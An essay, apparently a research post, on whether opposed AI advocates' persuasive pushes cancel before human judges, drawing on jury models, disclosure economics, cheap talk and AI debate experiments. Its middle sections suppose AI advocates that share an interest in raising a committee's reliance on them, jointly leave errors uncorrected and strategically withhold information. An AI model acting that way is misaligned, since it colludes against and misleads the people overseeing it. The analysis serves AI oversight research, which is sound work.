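Other judges hold on to their opinions too firmly. In an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one with evidence that it deters crime and one with evidence that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation. Afterwards, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents believed in it less.

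Such a judge multiplies each push by a weight that depends on which side it supports. Suppose a committee member starts at −1, or 27%, and gives arguments against a phase-out a weight of 1.2 and arguments for it a weight of 0.8. Two opposing pushes of size 1 add up to −0.4, so the member ends at 20%. Two opposing pushes of size 20 add up to −8, so the member ends almost certain that the phase-out is wrong. The same size-20 pushes would leave a colleague who started at 73% with the opposite weights almost certain that it is right.

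Researchers dispute how common this is. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) lists five later studies in which people's views moved further apart after they saw mixed evidence, on subjects from caffeine to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, counted a change as genuine polarization only if someone went from a moderate view to an extreme one, not from no view to a moderate one. It found that such polarization did occur, but infrequently. None of Coppock's survey experiments showed a backlash, which is also a reason to doubt that polarization is the usual response.

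Jern and colleagues also argue that people whose beliefs move apart may be reasoning correctly. In their example, two doctors see the same high cholesterol result. The result suggests one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and another if it is high, and the doctors disagree about the blood sugar. Both update by Bayes' rule and end up further apart. This can't happen if the likelihood of the evidence depends only on which hypothesis is true, but it can when another factor, like blood sugar, also affects what the evidence means.

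For the death penalty, the other factor could be bias among researchers. Suppose a supporter believes that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most expect no deterrence. A study that finds deterrence anyway is then strong evidence. The supporter might think such a study is four times as probable if deterrence is real as if it isn't, and that a study finding no deterrence is only one and a half times as probable if deterrence isn't real as if it is. Together the two studies multiply the supporter's odds that deterrence is real by about 2.7, which raises a 73% belief to 88%. An opponent who thinks most researchers expect deterrence moves as far in the other direction.

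The Bayesian reply may show that these judges are rational, but it doesn't show that opposing arguments cancel out. A committee member who thinks activists stage their footage and one who thinks the meat industry buys its studies will assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. No pair of advocates can then be equally strong for both members unless the advocates also change what the members believe about activists and industry.

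### Judges who discount both sides

The judge in these examples favours one side, but a judge can also distrust both. The blog post *Evidence under adversarial conditions* defends ignoring a large class of information instead of treating it as Bayesian evidence. It compares how its author reads about the stock market with the rules on what lawyers may tell juries.

Superhuman persuaders make this attitude more reasonable. If an advocate can build an equally convincing case for either side, a convincing case is as probable when its conclusion is false as when it is true. Its convincingness therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The judge can still learn from anything in the case that they can check, such as the number of hens in a cage, but not from how compelling the case seems overall. If the judge stops listening altogether, the two advocates' influence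 cancels perfectly, but the judge also hears none of the merits.

Distrust can also reverse the effect of an argument. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) designed a game in which two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides the average length is above five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Each shows the judge one stick. Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When the contestant arguing for "longer" showed only a six-inch stick, or the other contestant showed only a four-inch stick, these participants moved away from that contestant's conclusion, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed close to neutral, at 50.1.

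The suspicious participants had a good reason. If the longest of the five sticks is six inches and the lengths of the other four are evenly spread between one and six inches, the expected average of all five is only four inches.

Seeing both contestants' best sticks is much more useful than seeing only one. If the longest stick is nine inches, the shortest is four, and the rest are evenly spread between them, the expected average is halfway, at six and a half. A judge who allows for selection on both sides can therefore arrive at a simple rule that balances the two, under which sticks of eight and two inches cancel. But the judge has to know that each contestant found and showed its best stick. The judge also has to know how long a stick can be, and a moral argument has no such scale.

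Courts can do more with partisan evidence than believe or discount it. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) models a court that may appoint its own expert, rely on one or both litigants, or decide based on what it already believes. Litigants who expect a court to discount one-sided reports may do better by revealing something unfavourable to their own side. An advocate for a phase-out might admit that some farmers would lose their living, partly to make the rest of the case more credible.

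Some people barely change their minds, whoever is speaking. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their view after every message from an AI persuader. They found one group of 44 people who moved by an average of 4 points out of 100 in the AI's direction, and another of 40 who moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The people who barely moved may have distrusted the AI or found its arguments weak. On a committee with both kinds of people, the verdict could depend on what the unmoved members thought beforehand and on how the others responded to the opening messages.

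### From a degree of belief to a verdict

A committee that has to make a recommendation needs a standard for turning its degree of belief into a verdict. Legal theory usually models a juror as convicting if they think the probability of guilt is above a threshold. *Judge Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* compared judges' and juries' views of the same trials and found that judges convict more often than juries when the evidence is of medium strength. It attributes this to judges having a lower threshold. Two people who reach the same degree of belief after a hearing can therefore give opposite verdicts if their thresholds differ.

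Suppose the committee will recommend a phase-out only if it is at least 75% confident. In the earlier illustration, an undecided judge heard merits worth +0.5 and ended at 62% after a perfect cancellation. At that level of confidence, the committee would recommend keeping animal farming, although the merits favoured ending it. This burden of proof may be sensible for a change that is hard to reverse, but it doesn't come from the hearing. The threshold also determines how much a residual matters. If the merits were worth 1.15, the committee would be 76% confident and a residual of −0.06 would change the verdict, whereas if they were worth 3, even a residual of −1 would leave it unchanged.

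*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) criticises the threshold model for ruling out too little. It proves that the model can represent almost any pattern of verdicts, as long as the juror satisfies two weak conditions. One such juror convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, whatever they say. A judge's verdicts may therefore fit a formula for adding evidence even if the judge ignored the arguments.

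Research on juries suggests that many jurors judge the evidence as a story rather than adding it up. According to the story model, which *Diverging Decisions?* summarises, jurors build a narrative from the testimony and choose the available verdict that fits it best. If two advocates offer equally good stories, such a juror adopts one rather than settling halfway between them. A small difference in fit can then decide how the juror interprets all the evidence, including items that would have favoured the other side if the juror had added up the evidence.

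### Whether competition can correct a naive and biased jury

The economists Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reach a more optimistic result about judges who combine evidence badly. They model a civil trial with a jury that is naive, because it treats the evidence as a random sample when each litigant has shown only what helps its own case, and biased, because it starts with a prior opinion. They show that this jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

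As Botelho explains the model, the fact in dispute is like the probability p that a coin lands heads. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Both litigants know p, and each can pay to flip the coin as often as they like. The jury's prior works like a set of flips that it imagines it has already seen, a heads and b tails. If the plaintiff reports h heads and the defendant reports t tails, the jury's estimate is

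(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

A simplified calculation shows why the estimate comes out right. Let N be the total on the bottom line. One more head raises the estimate by about (b + t)/N², and one more tail lowers it by about (a + h)/N². The plaintiff needs 1/p flips on average to get a head, and the defendant needs 1/(1 − p) to get a tail. Each stops when another favourable result would cost more than it gains. At that point

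(b + t) / (a + h) = (1 − p) / p

and the jury's estimate is exactly p. The side with the truth behind it gets favourable results more cheaply, so it reports more of them.

Suppose p is 0.6, the case is worth as much as 500 flips, and the jury starts with 2 imaginary heads and 8 imaginary tails, an estimate of 20%. The plaintiff reports 70 heads and the defendant 40 tails. Together with the imaginary flips, that makes 72 heads out of 120, so the jury's estimate is now 60%. If the jury starts with 8 heads and 2 tails instead, the litigants report 64 heads and 46 tails, and the estimate is again 60%. The jury's initial bias doesn't affect the final estimate because the litigant it disfavours works harder.

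Unlike in the cancellation claim, the litigants correct the jury by pushing unequally, in amounts that depend on the truth and the jury's bias. Rules that make them report equal amounts would stop the correction. If each may report only 40 results, the jury that started at 20% ends at 47% whether p is 0.5 or 0.6. If a committee gives two AI advocates the same word limit, neither can overwhelm it with material, but the side with more good evidence can't show that it has more.

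The result also depends on the form of the bias. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, studied a different form and found that it generally does affect the outcome. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the bias consists of extra imaginary flips, which enough real flips can outweigh. If the jury instead counted every tail twice and p were 0.6, the litigants would still report three heads for every two tails, but the jury's estimate would be 3 out of 7, or 43%, however many flips the litigants made. Biased assimilation is more like this double-counting because it changes the weight of each new argument, so more evidence doesn't dilute it.

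Both litigants also have to take part. If the jury starts with 2 imaginary heads and 198 imaginary tails, the defendant has no reason to report anything. The plaintiff stops after reporting about 44 heads, and the jury's estimate is 19% instead of 60%. Farmer and Pecorino add that litigants who can foresee a strongly biased jury change which cases they bring and which they defend, which lowers the quality of those cases.

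The naive jury is the most realistic part of the model. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, designed a laboratory task in which anyone who understood selective evidence could easily allow for it, and found that essentially nobody did so optimally. The model's other conditions are harder to meet in a moral debate. In the model, the jury can verify each result, so nobody can invent a head, and the true answer makes its own supporting evidence easier to find. There is no obvious reason why the better moral position should be easier to argue for, especially for AI advocates that can produce arguments for either side with almost no effort. They are more likely to be limited by the judge's attention than by the effort of another flip, and a shared limit on reports produced the 47% in the example.

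### Human judges of disputed COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how people with strong prior views respond to opposed AI advocates. Its judges were 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical beliefs, recruited from an initial pool of 650. They assessed 121 factual claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

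In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false". Both cited sources they had received, and the judge could question either one. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Lead of debate afterwards |
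|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points measure how much better judges did with debate than with consultancy, not how much they improved during a debate. The sceptical judges' 4.7-point gain could be due to chance. During the debates, both groups improved by about 7 points. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges mainly because hearing from a single consultant made them worse.

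The sessions with mainstream judges also show that adding an opponent weakened the wrong side more than the right side. When a consultant argued alone for a wrong answer, 60% of the judges who had started out right changed their minds, compared with only about 13% in debates. When a consultant argued alone for the right answer, over 78% of the judges who had started out wrong changed their minds, compared with about 43% in debates. Two copies of one model were thus far from cancelling each other out, and the side arguing for the right answer had the advantage. However, some of these percentages are based on only about 40 sessions.

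Judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score, which measures error in probability judgements, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Judges were overconfident in both, most of all when they said they were more than 80% sure.

The experiment is a weaker test of bias than it may appear. Rahman and colleagues selected the judges for their general beliefs about COVID-19, but both groups began with nearly the same accuracy on the specific claims, so the sceptics' beliefs had not misled them much there. The advocates also had real sources to cite, and each claim had a checkable answer.

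As a judge in the same set-up, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5%, higher than theirs, when it played a person with the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges. But it agreed with those judges' verdicts only 66% of the time, so it isn't a good stand-in for them. Telling the debaters about the persona made little difference, as accuracy was 77.3% when they didn't know it.

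### The starting view after a perfect sum

Suppose two committee members meet every condition for adding: the arguments are independent or the members allow for their overlap, the weights don't depend on which side is speaking, and the pushes cancel exactly. If they start at 27% and 73%, and the merits add 0.5 to each one's log-odds, they end at 38% and 82%. Both have learned the same amount from the merits, but they still disagree, and their log-odds are 2 apart, as they were before the hearing.

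In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debates between two equal advocates corrected judges' mistakes less often when the judges were more confident. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence ended with the right one, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

Averaging and belief adjustment weaken the judge's starting view whether or not it was well founded, and they can also lose good reasons. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the litigants remove that view only by pushing unequally hard. A judge who adds up the arguments correctly can move further only by hearing new merits. Repeating the same hearing wouldn't help, because the judge has already counted its arguments.

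## Zero-sum incentives and the interests both advocates share

The judge hears the merits only if an advocate presents them, and advocates choose what to say based on what they gain from it. Suppose Advocate A's reward is the judge's final confidence in a phase-out, in percentage points, and Advocate B's reward is 100 minus that number. If B falsely claims that caged hens rarely break bones and the judge's confidence falls from 60% to 50%, A can win back the ten points by producing the inspection records. Any distortion that raises one advocate's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so the other always has a reason to expose it.

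A reason to correct a false claim may not be enough. A also has to know about the records, the judge has to understand them, and the correction has to help A more than another use of those words would. If A could use the same hundred words for a new argument worth twelve points, A will leave the false claim uncorrected. And if a distortion doesn't change the judge's confidence, neither advocate has anything to win back by correcting it.

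### A reward for winning and an interest in what the judge believes

The reward in the original debate game is zero-sum, but it depends only on who wins. A hearing can also affect a committee's views on which experts to trust, how urgent the subject is and whether to hold similar hearings. Two barristers who oppose each other over a verdict can both want people to keep hiring barristers. AI advocates might share a similar interest if, for example, their supplier had trained the underlying model to retain customers before anyone trained it to debate.

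Suppose two AI advocates, A and B, each care about the verdict and also, with weight w, about how much the committee will rely on AI advocates in future. B has misread a study. Pointing this out would gain A 3 points on the verdict but lower the committee's reliance by 2, because it would show that AI advocates misread studies. A will stay quiet only if 2w exceeds 3, so w must be above 1.5. Now suppose both advocates have misread the study, in ways that offset each other. Correcting the record would gain neither of them anything on the verdict, so any w above zero keeps both quiet. A shared interest too weak to stop A from exposing an error that B badly needs can therefore still leave an error uncorrected when it makes no difference to who wins.

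### What opposition leaves in place

Pushes can be written as pairs of numbers, with movement towards a phase-out first and the committee's reliance on AI advocates second. Let A's push be (+5, +2) and B's be (−5, +2). Together they come to

(+5, +2) + (−5, +2) = (0, +4)

The two advocates' effects cancel on the phase-out, where they disagree, but add up on reliance on advisers, where they share an interest. If A had spoken alone, the committee would have ended up 5 too far towards a phase-out but only 2 too reliant on its advisers, rather than 4. Debate therefore does worse than consultancy on the second scale. If both advocates were ten times as persuasive, the committee would end up at (0, +40).

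None of the usual checks would detect this shared push. Each side wins half its cases. When the advocates swap sides, their pushes become (−5, +2) and (+5, +2). The total is unchanged, so averaging over both versions of the debate doesn't remove the shared push.

The shared part can also affect later verdicts. Suppose the committee member from the earlier illustration, who accepts only a fifth of what advocates offer, comes to accept three fifths after several hearings. In the next debate, the merits are worth +0.5 and the residual is −1. If the member starts undecided, they would have ended at 48% at the old level of trust but end at 43% at the new one, further on the wrong side.

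### Framings, missing options and shared weaknesses

Two advocates can share an interest in a framing without planning to. For example, both might accept that the committee has to decide this year. A doesn't want a delay because the farms would stay open, and B doesn't want one because nobody will invest in a barn while the question is pending. The committee may then never hear the case for waiting, even if it ought to wait for better research on fish.

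Both advocates may also leave out the same option. Suppose each earns 100 points for a win and currently wins half the time. If either mentions welfare reform, which would keep the farms but remove cages and crates, the committee will choose it 40% of the time and each advocate's side 30% of the time. Each advocate's expected reward then drops from 50 points to 30, so neither mentions it. The reward is zero-sum between the two verdicts the designers had in mind, but both advocates lose if the committee picks a third.

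Different scoring would change this. If a verdict for reform counted as 70 points for B and 30 for A, B's expected reward would rise to 58 and B would bring up reform. But the designers could write that rule only if they had already thought of reform.

Both cases may also share a weakness. For example, both sides' figures may rest on the same poor forecast of demand for meat. If exposing this lowers A's case by 3 points and B's by 5, A gains an advantage and so has a reason to expose it. If it lowers both by 4, neither side has a reason to. Under zero-sum incentives, then, the only weaknesses that stay hidden are those that hurt both sides equally, or so nearly equally that the advantage is too small to justify the words needed to explain them.

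*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) describes how the American party press covered the Crédit Mobilier scandal, which involved bribes paid mainly to Republican congressmen. A Republican paper in Albany called the accusation a lie. Democratic and independent papers gave the story more space and reported more of the key facts, so a reader who bought papers from both sides was in a good position to learn the truth. This worked because the bribes had gone mostly to one party. If they had gone equally to both, neither party's papers would have had much to gain by printing the story, and readers would have depended on the independents. A nominally independent paper, the *New York Sun*, was the one that broke the story.

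AI persuaders can also benefit from leaving things out. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), language models tried to shift another model's stance on a claim, and revealing part of the relevant information often worked better than revealing all of it or none. A small model rewarded for the shifts it produced came to persuade about as well as much larger ones. These persuaders had no opponent, who would have had good reason to supply missing information about the disputed claim, but not information that neither side wanted revealed.

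### When interested parties bring out the facts

Economists have mostly asked whether parties with something to gain will reveal what they know, not whether their influence cancels. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who offer information that the judge can verify, so they can withhold facts but can't usefully invent them. A sophisticated judge who knows what a party wants and what it is likely to know may not need a second party.

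Suppose an egg company has an inspection score between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely, and everybody knows that it has one. If it says nothing, the judge might guess 5. Companies with scores above 5 will then publish them, so the judge will infer that a silent company scored below 5, or 2.5 on average. Now companies above 2.5 publish as well. This continues until only a company with the worst score stays silent, and the judge can then infer that score too.

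Few committees are that suspicious or that well informed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties doesn't generally make up for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's version of this condition, at least one party must prefer that people know the truth, whatever it turns out to be.

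When two advocates compete for a zero-sum reward on a single quantity, one of them gains from revealing the full facts whenever those facts would change the judge's estimate. If the judge gives A's claim a 40% chance of being true and the full facts support 60%, A wants them known, and if they support 20%, B does. The judge gets to the right answer because one advocate had the facts and a motive to show them, even if the two are not equally persuasive. This can fail where the advocates share an interest. If both want the judge to keep relying on advocates, neither gains by presenting facts that would reduce that reliance.

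The result also depends on disclosure costs being low. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models two senders who may each hold a piece of genuine evidence, which they can show or hide. Each wants the judge's belief to be as high or as low as possible. If neither showing nor hiding has a cost, adding a second sender doesn't change what the first one shows. If showing evidence is costly, each sender shows less when the other is more informative, and the judge can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one.

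For example, suppose showing evidence is enough trouble that A will do it only for a gain of at least 10 points in the judge's confidence. A's evidence supports 50%, and the judge will settle at 40% if A says nothing. Without an opponent, A gains exactly 10 points by showing the evidence, which is just enough. With an opponent about to speak, A expects whatever the opponent reveals to move the judge, on average, towards what A believes is the truth, perhaps from 40% to 44%. Showing the evidence would then gain A only 6 points, so A holds it back. This is true whichever way the opponent wants to push the judge.

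When hiding evidence carries a penalty, for example because an auditor may find out, the effect reverses. A would hide evidence only if silence left the judge with a more favourable view of A's side than the evidence would. A expects the opponent's evidence to correct some of that difference, so A gains less from hiding its own. Kartik and colleagues find that an additional advocate then always helps the judge, both by supplying information and by leading the others to disclose more. A hearing with word limits is probably closer to the case where disclosure carries the penalty, since every fact an advocate presents takes the place of another.

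### Paying advocates to look for evidence

The best-known economic argument for advocates starts from a kind of cancellation. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered a decision-maker who needs people to find evidence and can pay them only according to the resulting decision. In the model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate it in *Sequential Advocacy*, the decision-maker can make a change in one direction, make a change in the other, or keep the status quo. Evidence for one side alone justifies a change, while evidence for both sides, or for neither, justifies the status quo.

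Suppose the committee can expand animal farming, phase it out or leave it alone, and it hires one investigator who earns a bonus for any change. Each search, for or against, has a 40% chance of finding something. With one search, the investigator earns the bonus 40% of the time. With two, the chance is 48%, because in 16% of cases the searches find evidence on both sides and the committee changes nothing. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 8 percentage points. If searches succeeded 60% of the time, the second would lower the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%. An investigator who could search one side at a time would stop after finding something.

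Each of the two advocates searches its own side and earns a bonus only if the committee moves toward that side, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is enough to make searching worthwhile, and on average the committee pays exactly what the two searches cost. To get both searches from the single investigator, the committee would have to offer a bonus of 12.5 times the cost of one search, and on average it would pay three times what the two searches cost.

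In this argument, opposing pieces of evidence cancel each other, and rightly so, since a committee with equally good evidence for expanding farming and for ending it should perhaps do neither. But a single investigator who foresees that conflicting findings will cancel in the decision stops looking, so the committee hires two advocates to find the evidence on both sides. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, so their version doesn't cover advocates who are more persuasive than their evidence warrants.

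The advocates' pay isn't zero-sum. If both find evidence, the committee keeps the status quo and neither is paid. They would do better if one hid its evidence and they shared the other's bonus, which is one reason the assumption about concealment matters so much.

Beniers and colleagues add that once A has found early evidence for a phase-out, B can at best bring the committee back to the status quo, and B will stop searching unless it is paid for that. But then an advocate can also be paid for a status quo it did nothing to bring about. They suggest letting one advocate search first and setting the other's pay afterwards, which is cheaper but slower, or less thorough if time is short. A reward tied to the judge's confidence avoids part of the problem, because B earns as much for moving a judge from 80% to 50% as for moving one from 50% to 20%.

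### Experts whose word the judge cannot check

Much of what experts tell a committee is what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two such experts in turn about a single quantity. In their 2001 model, consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. This result strongly supports using experts with opposed interests, though the benefit is better information for the decision-maker.

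Questions with several dimensions are different. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that a judge who hears from more than one expert can generically learn everything, even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The judge does this by believing each expert only where that expert has no reason to mislead.

Suppose the earlier pairs of numbers now stand for what the advocates want. A would like the judge to end 5 above the truth on the first scale and 2 above it on the second, and B would like 5 below and 2 above. A small shift in the judge's view in the direction (+2, −5) brings it no closer to what A wants, because (2 × 5) − (5 × 2) = 0, so A has no motive to mislead the judge along that line. For B, the corresponding direction is (+2, +5). Because the two directions are not parallel, a judge who listens to each advocate only about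 that advocate's direction can combine the answers to locate the truth on both scales.

This works because the advocates share an interest. If B wanted (−5, −2), the exact opposite of A, both would be trustworthy along the same line, and the judge could trust neither about the rest. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, in its working-paper version, gives linear independence of the senders' ideal points as a sufficient condition, assuming simultaneous reports and quadratic preferences. Advocates with exactly opposed interests don't satisfy it. This is a problem for the cancellation argument, because the exact opposition that would make the advocates' pushes cancel on every scale also rules out this way of learning from them.

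The method is demanding because the judge has to know the direction of each advocate's bias. If A actually wants (+5, +3), it cares where the judge ends up along (+2, −5) and will slant its answers. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, model a judge who is uncertain about both the direction and the size of each bias and can choose only from a limited set of policies. That is closer to a committee's position, especially when nobody has measured the AI advocates' interests beyond winning.

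People may be more honest than game-theoretic models imply. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports experiments in which competition between experts led them to tell the truth more often than the theory predicted. Whether AI advocates share this tendency presumably depends on their training.

### When competition reveals less

Competition can also reduce how much information is revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more than 50% likely to work well. Each company can either publish a test that shows every patient whether its drug works for them or publish nothing. The table shows the resulting market shares, with Company 1's first.

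| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company loses customers by publishing, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. If the two colluded, both would publish, and patients would be better informed. Their game isn't zero-sum, because the total market grows from 50% to 68% when patients have the information. If each company could test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, because each would gladly show patients where the other's drug fails.

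The general condition is that, whatever the others reveal, each sender can add on its own any further information that all of them together could supply. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that when this condition holds, senders never reveal more by colluding than by competing, whatever their preferences. They also prove that when it fails, senders with certain preferences reveal more by colluding. Two copies of one model with the same sources come close to meeting the condition. A word limit takes them further from it, because neither copy can then present everything that the two could present together.

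Their model also shows which facts can stay hidden. If the condition holds and all senders can access the same information, an outcome is stable whenever no sender would gain by revealing more. Full disclosure is always stable, because no sender can take back what another has revealed. Silence is also stable if it suits all the senders, as with the silence about welfare reform. Under a strictly zero-sum reward, whatever hurts one advocate helps the other, so information can stay hidden only if it doesn't affect either one's expected reward.

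How a zero-sum contest is scored can determine whether either advocate seeks decisive evidence. Suppose the judge is 50% confident in advocate A's position, and a study whose result neither advocate can predict would move that confidence to 100% or 0% with equal probability. If each advocate's reward is the judge's confidence in their side, each expects 50 points with or without the study, so neither has a reason to ask for it. If instead A wins only when the judge's confidence reaches 75%, and B wins otherwise, A is certain to lose without the study and has an even chance with it, so A will ask for it.

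Two of the model's assumptions fit AI advocates badly. It assumes that no sender can drown out another with useless messages, because the judge processes everything effortlessly, and that all senders reveal their information at the same time. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when senders take turns, each may withhold something it would like known, for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. For example, if both advocates care about being believed in later hearings, neither will start the exchange of attacks on funding described earlier.

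### Adding advocates and rewarding exposure

Designers can change the incentives they started with. They could add an advocate for welfare reform, or reward any advocate who exposes something the others left out.

Competition between news outlets can make a story harder to suppress. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat in which a government bribes newspapers to keep a story out of print. A newspaper that prints it alone earns R, so each bribe must be at least R. If R is 10 and suppression is worth 25 to the government, it can afford to silence two newspapers but not three. Diversity among outlets also helps. When a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, three television networks declined to release them before the *Washington Post* agreed to.

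Adding newspapers helps because whichever one prints the story profits from it. An advocate for welfare reform must likewise gain from raising it, and someone must first think of appointing that advocate. The committee could also appoint advocates for a tax on meat, a ban on imports and a ten-year delay, but six advocates in an hour-long hearing would get only ten minutes each. Gentzkow and Shapiro also point out that new competitors add little if they all draw on the same sources, as more copies of the same model would.

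Adding advocates does not counteract an interest that all of them share. If a third advocate also makes the committee 2 points more reliant on AI advocates, the total rises from 4 to 6. The committee could pay another advocate to argue that it relies on AI advocates too much, but that advocate would gain whether or not the criticism was fair, and would need an opponent of its own. The committee would have to do the same for every other belief on which the original two agree. A supplier that trained all the advocates could also have given them the same interest from the start.

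Formal results on whether more senders help are mixed too. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) presents a cheap-talk model in which the judge can't fully learn the truth even from arbitrarily many senders. According to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, a decision-maker may prefer to consult only one biased expert even when a second with the opposite bias is available.

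A bonus for exposing omissions addresses the problem more directly. In the example about welfare reform, each advocate expects 50 points if both keep quiet and 30 if reform comes up. If the advocate who raises it also takes 25 points from the other, raising it brings 55 points, so someone will. With a bonus of only 10 points, the choice depends on what each advocate expects the other to do. An advocate who expects the other to keep quiet gets 50 points by keeping quiet too and 40 by speaking. One who expects the other to speak gets 20 by keeping quiet and 30 if they both speak at once and split the credit. Silence and exposure are then both stable, and the designers can't be sure which they will get.

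The designers also have to set the bonus without knowing how much the advocates would lose from the undiscovered omission. A very large bonus would avoid this problem, but it would reward advocates for spending the hearing on trivial omissions. If the bonus comes from the designers rather than from the other advocate, both advocates can profit by leaving things out for each other to find, which gives them a new shared interest.

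Somebody must also decide which omissions were important enough to earn the bonus. If the judge decides, the advocates will try to persuade the judge on that question too, and a superhuman persuader could make a minor omission look serious. A second judge who reviews the transcript later would avoid some of this pressure but would depend on the same advocates to learn what was missing.

The analysis by Kartik and colleagues suggests penalizing concealment instead. The penalties have to outweigh the burden of disclosure, including the space it takes up. One of their examples is the \$70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. The regulators could eventually count those claims. But if two advocates never mention that a phase-out would also end animal lives that might have been worth living, no later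 record will show that the committee missed something, and an auditor would have to think of the point on their own.

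## Experiments with opposing AI advocates on moral questions

Most experiments with opposed AI advocates use questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used moral and opinion questions. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. In another, someone has promised to drive their brother home from hospital and then gets a last-minute ticket to a concert they have wanted to see since childhood.

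The researchers began with 250 moral scenarios and 50 opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and a model's most common answer counted as its view. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

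The four models debated each other in every pairing, with three turns of about 200 words each. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, was always the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying. In simultaneous debates, neither model saw the other's argument until the next round. In these debates, each model argued each side, and the judge read every debate in both orders. In consultancy, the judge could question the model. Each question produced 12 verdicts from sequential debates, 24 from simultaneous ones and 8 from consultancy.

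### Differences between the debaters

A model's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, sums up a model's results in one number, so that the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

In the simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Elo ratings ranged from +111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini, a gap of 199. Elo is a log-odds scale on which a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one, so this gap is about 1.1 in the units used earlier. If the odds of winning can stand in for the judge's degree of belief, that is about twice the +0.5 that the merits contributed in the illustration.

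Every model argued both sides of each question in this format, so a judge who always chose the same side would have given each model a win rate of exactly 50%. The identity of the debater must therefore have changed some verdicts, though perhaps not many. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 simultaneous contests, but only 185 were left after Carro and colleagues excluded ties to test the pairings for statistical significance. On most questions, then, the two models seem to have tied after swapping sides.

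No model debated a copy of itself, so the experiment didn't test equal advocates directly. The most evenly matched pairings were Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o and GPT-4o against Gemini, and even in those the stronger model won 56% of the time.

### Arguing for and against one's own view

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, and they also won more often on that side in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, two copies of the same model are not equally persuasive when assigned opposite sides, because only one argues for the side it already favoured.

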